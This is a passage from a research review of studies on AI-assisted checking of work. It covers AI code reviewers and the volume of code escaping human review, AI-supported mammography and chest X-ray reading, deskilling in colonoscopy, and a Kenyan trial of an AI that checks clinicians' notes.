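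Programmers elsewhere have acted on AI comments much less often. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. OpenAI's higher figures may reflect its emphasis on precision, a better model, or programmers who are keener on AI. OpenAI also counted any change to the code after a comment, which is a looser measure than adoption of a specific suggestion.

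Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that developers merged 45.2% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. This is weak evidence about bugs, because good reviewers stop bad code from being merged and projects may leave the pull requests they care least about to AI. Chowdhury and Ferdous blame the lower merge rate on noisy comments, which they found on many of the abandoned pull requests, but they did not measure the noise on the merged ones.

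### AI reviewers now catch most known bugs by themselves

If reviewers with AI help find about the same share of bugs as the AI finds alone, improvements in the AI matter. Amro and Alalfi found in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) that GitHub's review tool often missed serious security flaws and commented mostly on style and typos. Results from 2026 are much better.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested ten models on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. In half of them, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the code was merged, while in the rest everyone had missed it until afterwards. Each model had to describe the bug in one of its five most important comments, without being told that the code contained a bug.

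The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs and cost about $3 per pull request. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is more relevant to assisted checking because it suggests that an AI could have told reviewers about most of the bugs they missed.

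Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%. The human reviewers had by definition caught one half of the bugs, and the AI would add 64.2% of the other half:

$$50\%+0.642\times50\%=82.1\%$$

This number depends on the assumptions that reviewers would still find everything they found without the AI and would accept every correct comment it made. No human reviewer worked with the AI to produce it. In Tufano and colleagues' study, developers kept most of the AI's comments but stopped finding many problems of their own. To get close to 82.1%, a team would probably need its reviewers to look at the code before seeing the AI's comments, as Tufano and colleagues also recommend. Reviewers who only edited the AI's list would end up nearer to 71.9%, still well above 50%.

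People and AI find different problems, so combining them is promising. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made only 10% of the comments that human reviewers made on the same code, but about 40% of its additional comments were meaningful. In Yang and colleagues' data, people were better at catching maintainability problems, while the AI was better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. In 2024, by contrast, GPT-4 mostly added minor points.

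The benchmark probably makes AI reviewers look better than they would be in many companies. Yang and colleagues ran four of the models on 800 more pull requests from two large private codebases, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. This was partly because only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowing the rest of the code or how the program behaved when it ran. The benchmark also contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it does not count false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments on each pull request, but its score depends only on whether one of the first five matched the known bug.

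When the AI missed a bug, it had usually opened the right file. Across the six strongest models, it opened the faulty file in 95.6% of attempts, commented on that file in 80.2%, and correctly described the bug in 56.2%. The programmer's description sometimes misled it. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both the pull request and a code comment.

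### Newer experiments measure time and trust more often than bugs

Since 2024, experiments on AI code review have mostly measured outcomes other than the number of bugs found. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI reviewer on more than 200 engineers at the Indian healthcare company TATA 1mg. The tool cut average review time by 23% per pull request and 40% per line of code, according to *Intuition to Evidence* (2025). The company sells the tool, so it has an interest in a good result. Because the main outcome was time, reviewers may have become more efficient or merely less careful.

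In late 2024, Meta ran randomised trials of a different kind of help, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). When a human reviewer left a comment, GPT-4o drafted a code change to address it. The drafts were meant to save code authors time, but reviewers who could see them spent 6.7% longer on each review. After Meta hid the drafts from reviewers unless they chose to open them, the slowdown was no longer measurable. Neither trial measured how many bugs reviewers found. Faster reviews may also do little to relieve overloaded teams. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't.

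In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar each review two real pull requests with OpenAI's o4-mini. For one pull request, the AI provided a summary and a list of possible problems at the start, while for the other it only answered questions. Most developers preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. One worried about concentrating on the AI's suggestions and missing something else, as Tufano and colleagues' developers did. The researchers collected opinions and did not count bugs, so the experiment cannot show whether having the AI's review first helped developers find more bugs.

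*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether explanations help. In the experiment, 34 participants saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject a pull request, either alone, with review comments, or with comments and detailed explanations marked on the code. Participants trusted the most detailed version most, but they agreed with the AI most often, 89% of the time, when they saw comments without detailed explanations. Agreement is good only when the AI is right, and the experiment did not test whether participants noticed when it was wrong.

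Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested this on a narrower task in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and half were wrong. Programmers correctly accepted 74% of the right assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases.

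Some assertions came with an AI-written comment explaining them in plain English, but the comments did not improve the programmers' judgement overall. Inaccurate comments led to more mistakes than accurate ones, and made programmers more confident than they were with no comment. Even the accurate comments only restated what the assertion required, so programmers still had to notice for themselves when the requirement was wrong. A critic model is meant to point out the mistake directly, which may help more, but the programmer would then have to judge whether the criticism was right.

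## What happens to code review when AI writes most of the code?

Experiments on code review usually give each reviewer a fixed amount of code. At work, the AI that helps reviewers also increases the amount of code they have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not cap engineers' use of commercial AI coding tools.

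The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. AI may not have caused all of the increase, and developers chose when to start using the tools. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they adopted the tools with the output of other developers at the company whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5-fold.

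### Reviewers approved far more code without comment

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by relying on AI review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
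| only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the number they didn't review grew faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. The number that no person reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

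An approval without comments leaves no evidence that anyone looked closely, but it is not always careless. The reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong, or the AI may already have raised the only problem.

Careful review also got slower. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging or closing. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The threshold for all pull requests had fallen back by then, but only because more of them skipped careful review. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than others from the first human review to the end, even after He and colleagues adjusted for author, month and size.

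### Stable revert rates are weak evidence about quality

Undoing and repairing code did not become a larger share of developers' work, as it might have if reviewers were letting more bad code through. The proportion of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Within a week of merging AI-written code, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other code. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general.

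These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues conclude no more than that. The figures could easily miss a smaller or slower decline. Reverts and fixes only reveal bugs that somebody has noticed, and people who read less code may notice fewer. The analysis of follow-up fixes covered at most two weeks and counted only fixes by the original author. The company may also have applied its AI label to safer changes.

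More worryingly, developers' bug-fix pull requests rose an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones, and He and colleagues had no bug-tracking data to show which. Some of the rise may also come from easier detection, because AI tools write more consistent titles, which make fixes easier to identify.

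Even if quality did not fall, human review may still have been useful. AI review spread and the models improved over the same period, so either could have made up for lost human attention. He and colleagues did not measure what share of bugs human reviewers and AI each caught.

### Reviewers say their work has changed but is no easier to keep up with

Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so its experience may not be typical.

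Some interviewees said AI catches the small mistakes and leaves them free to think about the design. Others had moved to higher-level concerns because they no longer had time to read every line. In the survey, 47% said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted more often than before, while 19% said this happened less often. Similarly, 40% said subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke the way most people viewed their email, which the team noticed only after merging it. However, pull requests were more likely to have a useful description.

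Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, and only 22% said it had become easier. Respondents who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty than those who didn't, and by one measure they had slightly more.

AI may still save reviewers time. Interviewees said they used AI because they had too much to review, so the people with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to use it. The respondents were also judging their own reviews, and people who miss a bug usually don't know it. More than half said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

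### People claim to be stricter with AI code, but often leave no trace of a review

Reviewers say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code than code written by a person. 43.9% said they would typically block an AI-written pull request if part of it remained uncertain and they had no time to verify it, while 19.4% said the same of one written by a person.

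*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. The public records showed no review on 61%, review only by AI on 23%, and some human participation on 16%.

Those percentages reflect the projects more than attitudes to AI code. In projects that had pull requests from both people and AI, people participated in 30.1% of the AI-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of their comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written code. Duma and colleagues counted silent approvals as no review, so people may have inspected more code than the records show.

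*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged AI-written pull requests and found no visible feedback or edits from reviewers on 79.1% of them. Reviewers gave feedback or made edits on 29 of the 49 pull requests from GitHub Copilot but only one of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex, though developers may have corrected some of Codex's work before opening the pull request. When people do discuss AI code, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports 11.8% more rounds of conversation than on human-written code. Reviewers may therefore be right that they give AI code extra scrutiny when they examine it, but much of it never gets that scrutiny.

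### How many errors escape

The number of errors that get past reviewers depends on how much work there is, how often it is flawed, how much of it they review, and how many of the flaws they find. Suppose that there are $N$ files, that a share $f$ of them each contain one error, and that people review a share $c$ of the files with recall $r$. There are $Nf$ errors, of which $Nfc$ are in files that somebody reviews and $Nfcr$ are found. The number that escape is therefore

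$$E=Nf-Nfcr=Nf(1-cr)$$

This assumes that reviewers choose files without regard to risk and that authors fix every error they find.

In the invented example from earlier, an unaided reviewer checked 100 files in ten hours and missed 8 of the 20 errors. With AI, recall rose from 60% to 70%, and the reviewer was fast enough to check 125 files in the same time. Now suppose that AI also lets the authors write 300 files in the time they used to take over 100, and that 20% are still flawed. The reviewer's 125 files contain 25 errors and the reviewer finds 17.5 of them on average. But there are 60 errors in all, so

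$$E=300\times0.2\times\left(1-\tfrac{125}{300}\times0.7\right)=42.5$$

The reviewer works faster and more thoroughly and finds 46% more errors in the same time, but more than five times as many get through as before. Hiring enough reviewers to check all 300 files would cut that number to 18, still more than twice the original eight.

Reviewers can catch more errors by choosing the riskiest files to check. If the 125 files they checked contained 40 of the 60 errors, 32 errors would escape instead of 42.5. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of the developers asked about their strategies said they already order their review queue by importance or by where they can add most value.

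### A lower flaw rate would help, but studies disagree about whether AI code has one

Halving the share of flawed files from 20% to 10% would halve the number of escaped errors, to about 21. The share would have to fall below 4% to bring the number back to eight.

Researchers have tried to compare the flaw rates of AI and human code by looking at what happens after merging, with conflicting results:

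- **Reverts:** Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found reverts within 90 days after 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of those from Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent. Three other agents were close to the human rate.
- **Follow-up fixes:** *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of AI-written pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.6% of human ones. The gap remained in comparisons within the same projects.
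- **Changes that introduced bugs:** *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that caused them and found mostly no significant difference between AI and human code.
- **Changes just before a fix:** In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it was AI-written less often than the amount of AI code would predict.

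People may give AI easier tasks, which would make its code look better in all of these comparisons. The results also depend on measurement choices. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied five published methods for studying merged AI code to one dataset, and could change each method's result by altering one such choice. It is therefore unclear whether AI raises or lowers the flaw rate, but none of the evidence suggests a fall as large as the example requires.

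The size of each change also matters. According to *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), some AI agents introduced more code quality issues than others mainly because their pull requests were larger. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were less likely to catch a bug in a large pull request, or in one that mixed several kinds of change. When pull requests nearly double in length, as they did at He and colleagues' company, each one may contain more flaws, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

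### Automated review can lower the error rate while the number of errors rises

AI can also review the files that nobody else does. If it catches a share $a$ of the errors in those files, and somebody fixes them, the formula becomes

$$E=Nf\left[c(1-r)+(1-c)(1-a)\right]$$

| Situation | Errors that escape |
|---|---|
| 100 files, all reviewed by people at 60% recall | 8 |
| 300 files, 125 reviewed by people at 70% recall | 42.5 |
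| The same, with half the flaw rate | 21.3 |
| The same, with the original flaw rate and AI catching 60% of errors in the other 175 files | 21.5 |
| The same, with both improvements | 10.8 |

At the original flaw rate, the AI would have to catch about 99% of the errors in the unreviewed files to bring the total back to eight. If the AI raises many false alarms, developers may also ignore its correct comments, which would make $a$ lower than the AI's own recall.

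A similar calculation shows what may have happened at He and colleagues' company. Suppose, using invented rates, that human reviews with written comments catch 60% of flaws, AI reviews catch 50%, and silent approvals catch none. Suppose also that the share of flawed pull requests stayed the same, and that human and AI reviews were distributed and caught flaws independently of each other. With the company's figures, the share of flaws escaping review would have fallen from about 69% to 51%. But because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number escaping would still have risen about 2.3-fold. The revert rate could therefore have fallen while users encountered more than twice as many bugs.

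## Do doctors find more disease when an AI helps them read images?

He and colleagues could not count the bugs that got past their company's reviewers, because some bugs are never found. Cancer screening is easier to study. When a radiologist (a doctor who reads medical images) misses a cancer, it usually causes symptoms or shows up on a later scan, and a cancer registry records it. Reading scans also resembles checking work because both involve looking for something rare. German radiologists read hundreds of mammograms a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A missed cancer can be fatal, which helps justify trials with tens of thousands of patients.

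But a radiologist reading a mammogram is looking for disease, not for mistakes in someone else's work. Looking for mistakes in a radiologist's written report is closer to proofreading. A mammogram also contains no explanation that could mislead the reader, whereas the descriptions of some pull requests misled AI reviewers. And because no AI produced the mammogram, the assisting AI can't share its maker's blind spots. AI assistance may therefore help more with scans than with checking code or legal documents.

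### A Swedish trial found more cancers with far fewer readings

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, screened about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022 and randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to one of two procedures. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the other procedure, an AI system called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the roughly 7% of scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

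Transpara also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the scan before turning on the marks. They were also told to call back every woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1%, unless the AI's result was obviously a false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, false alarms and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which surface between screenings, after two years of follow-up. The interval cancer counts below come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

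| | Standard screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity (recall among known cancers) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women called back | 765 | 772 |
| Share of women called back who had cancer | 25.5% | 30.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

Hernström and colleagues found that radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers (uncertainty range 9% to 51%) than in standard screening, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. They found 5.5 cancers per thousand readings, 2.3 times the 2.4 found in standard screening. Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, also rose, which matters because checkers can find more errors per hour while missing a larger share of them. The gain per reading is larger than the 21% to 56% speedups in most trials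 of early coding assistants. However, the study counted readings, not minutes, so the time saved may have been larger or smaller than the drop in readings suggests.

The evidence on missed cancers is less clear. The share of cancers that screening missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 12%. That 12% fall could be due to chance, since the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did. Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that some grow quickly after the scan and others are impossible to see on a mammogram.

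The two measures disagree because the AI group had 420 known cancers and the standard group had 355. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Some of the gap may be chance, but the standard group probably also had cancers that nobody had found after two years. If those cancers would eventually have become dangerous, standard screening caught less than the reported 73.8%, and AI helped more than the table shows. If they would never have caused harm, finding similar cancers in the AI group led to unnecessary treatment.

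Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue), which is reassuring. Among invasive cancers, though, the number of lowest-grade cases rose most, from 67 to 100. Results from the next round of screening would help show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

### The AI also decided how many people read each scan

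MASAI compared two ways of running a screening service, so its gain is not purely due to people reading scans better. The AI told radiologists which scans were risky, marked suspicious areas, and directed second readers to the scans most likely to contain cancer. No group of women had only one of these changes, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Still, most scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two, which by itself should have lowered detection, and the AI more than made up for that.

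The risk score was partly meant to change what radiologists expected. Hernström and colleagues describe a "beneficial bias" in which a high score should make radiologists search harder and a low score should make them less likely to raise a false alarm. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so telling a radiologist that cancer is unusually likely may help even without pointing to a particular spot. The radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, so they did not simply defer to the score.

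Other studies have used AI without reducing the number of readers. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every scan. On standard mammograms, they detected 8.1 cancers per thousand women with AI, compared with 5.7 among earlier patients whose scans were read without it. This suggests that AI can improve the reading itself, but the study had no randomised control group.

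Studies in Sweden and Hungary found increases in detection of only 4% to 5% when an AI was added to a single radiologist's reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, could not see the AI's results during the first reading, though the AI could send a scan to a meeting for discussion. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from showing radiologists the AI's results, but the studies also used different software.

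### Older software did not make radiologists more accurate

US radiologists were using computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms, years before modern AI. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) studied 43 screening facilities, seven of which adopted the technology. At those seven, the share of cancers radiologists detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies became about 20% more common.

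Lehman, Wellman and colleagues found no benefit from computer-aided detection in a larger study of more than 600,000 digital mammograms, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand women with or without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it. Among the radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower when they used the software.

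Several differences could explain why MASAI went better. The older software looked for features that engineers had largely chosen by hand, and it often marked harmless spots on healthy scans. Because well under 1% of scans contained cancer, nearly every mark was a false alarm, so radiologists had good reason to dismiss marks, including the few correct ones. Transpara learned what to look for from large numbers of scans, and it showed marks only on the riskier scans. The screening service could also use Transpara's overall score to decide where a second reader would be most useful.

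Another difference is that the radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study were already calling back many more doubtful cases. They raised false alarms on more than 8% of healthy women, compared with about 1.5% in MASAI, so the Swedish radiologists may have had more detectable cancers left to find. The US studies were also observational, so the facilities or patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Automation bias may also have cancelled some of the older software's benefit, since radiologists can search less carefully when a computer marks nothing. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports the same risk for newer AI.

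### Radiologists did no better with an AI that was more accurate than most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of showing radiologists an AI's predictions while keeping the rest of their work the same. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some cases with only the X-ray, some with the patient's clinical history, some with the AI's predictions, and some with both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that used only the X-ray to estimate the probability of each condition.

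Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. It also slowed the radiologists by about 4%. Seeing the patient's clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' average opinion by 4%.

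Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI's predictions strongly indicated that a condition was absent, and got worse when the predictions were uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain about a case, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

More information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists used it. They described each radiologist's final estimate, $p$, with the formula

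$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\,\log\frac{P(\text{AI's prediction}\mid\text{condition present})}{P(\text{AI's prediction}\mid\text{condition absent})}+d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the radiologist's estimate without AI. The first logarithm measures how strongly the AI's prediction favours the condition, and $b$ and $d$ are the weights that the radiologist puts on the AI and on their own judgement. An ideal reasoner would set both weights to 1, and would work out how much the AI's prediction added to what they had already seen.

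The radiologists gave the AI too little weight ($b$ = 0.26, $d$ = 0.88), the opposite of automation bias. They also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at.

Underweighting good advice wastes some of its value but still moves the estimate in the right direction, whereas treating the advice as independent can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have a condition. From an X-ray, a radiologist estimates a 60% chance that a patient has it, and the AI estimates 30%. With the weights above, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent would go up to 67%, because 30% is higher than the usual 10%. But the AI assessed the same image and gave a lower estimate, so the radiologist should probably go down. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists' way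 of reasoning pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

Doctors in hospitals may also underuse AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, examined disagreements over pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When radiologists overrode the AI to diagnose a clot, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared some of the clots.

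### Giving each case to a person or an AI

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and that an ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' judgements would be more accurate than 86% of them. Since radiologists did not combine the two well, the researchers recommend dividing the cases instead. The AI would decide the cases where its prediction is confident, and radiologists would decide most of the others without seeing its prediction.

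The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how much a missed condition costs. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If misses are extremely costly, radiologists should read about half of the cases, mostly without AI help. The most accurate division would still save about $4.90 of the $10 that a radiologist's reading costs. The best division in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study was similar, except that people saw the AI's evidence.

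Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's coauthors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2025). MASAI partly separated these roles, because its AI selected which scans needed a second reader. But the radiologists saw the AI's scores and made every final decision, and the procedure still worked well.

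One possible reason is that a mark on a mammogram gives a radiologist something to examine, unlike a bare probability of 30%. MASAI's radiologists also used the AI for many months and learned what happened to the women they called back, while Agarwal's participants saw fifty example cases before they started. Agarwal and colleagues found that many more cases should go to a person with AI help if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly. They also leave open whether their results apply to generative AI, which can explain its reasons.

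### AI helps doctors find more bowel growths, but mostly small ones

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can draw a box around a possible growth as it appears on the screen. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This rate does not measure recall, because an examination in which the doctor finds one adenoma and misses three still counts as a success.

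Randomised trials have consistently found that AI raises the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy and reduces the share of adenomas missed, particularly for the smallest growths, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. It adds only about nine seconds to each examination. However, doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, many of which would never have become cancer. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detection prevents deaths, but a large study called ACCEPT should help to show whether it does, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*.

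The benefit is less consistent in ordinary practice. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, which excludes the tiny growths that account for much of the gain in other studies. Among doctors who had done at most 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Among more experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% without AI and 26.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

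In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from AI assistance. This weakens the case that less experienced doctors have more to gain.

### Doctors may find less without AI after they get used to it

In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported that after doctors at four Polish centres started using AI in some colonoscopies, they found fewer adenomas in those they did without it. The detection rate in unaided colonoscopies fell from 28.4% in the three months before they started using AI to about 22% in the three months after. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* also describes this drop. Relying on AI may have weakened the doctors' own ability to search for adenomas.

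The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe it as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials. They also point out that a real loss of skill would affect many earlier trials, in which the same doctors examined some patients with AI and others without it. If using AI made the doctors worse at the unaided examinations, the difference between the groups overstates the benefit of AI. A fall of six percentage points in the control group would add six points to the apparent benefit.

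Other doctors offered different interpretations. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to tasks the AI does not do, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe only if doctors can still work when the AI fails or misleads them, and they recommend regular practice without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside theirs, are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the image when they had AI, which suggests that the doctors were waiting for the software to point things out.

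In their Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill. After they removed the AI, the detection rate was 36.3% among less experienced doctors and 27.2% among experienced ones, and neither rate differed significantly from before. This is compatible with the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. Any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. The Norwegian study could also have missed a modest change, because several of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the final phase.

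AI might even build trainees' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. However, the study included only six doctors.

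## Do clinicians catch more mistakes in decisions and drafts with AI help?

Clinicians also take histories, order tests, choose treatments and answer patients' messages, and language models can now comment on this work or draft it. Clinicians have already thought about the patient when an AI comments on their decision, but when it drafts a reply or suggests a diagnosis, they are checking its work, sometimes before forming any view of the case.

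### An AI that checked clinicians' notes reduced errors in Kenya

Most clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2024, Penda added a button to its medical records system that let clinicians request feedback from a language model. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the button's replacement, AI Consult, which checks every visit automatically.

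When a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. If the model finds no problem, the clinician sees a green tick. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up signals a serious one, which the clinician must acknowledge but can then overrule.

AI Consult gives feedback after the clinician has written down a decision but while the patient is still there, so the clinician can ask another question or order another test. Penda had considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

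From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. It also ran the model silently for the others, to record which alerts they would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had AI.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Reduction | Reduction in the first month |
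|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 4% |

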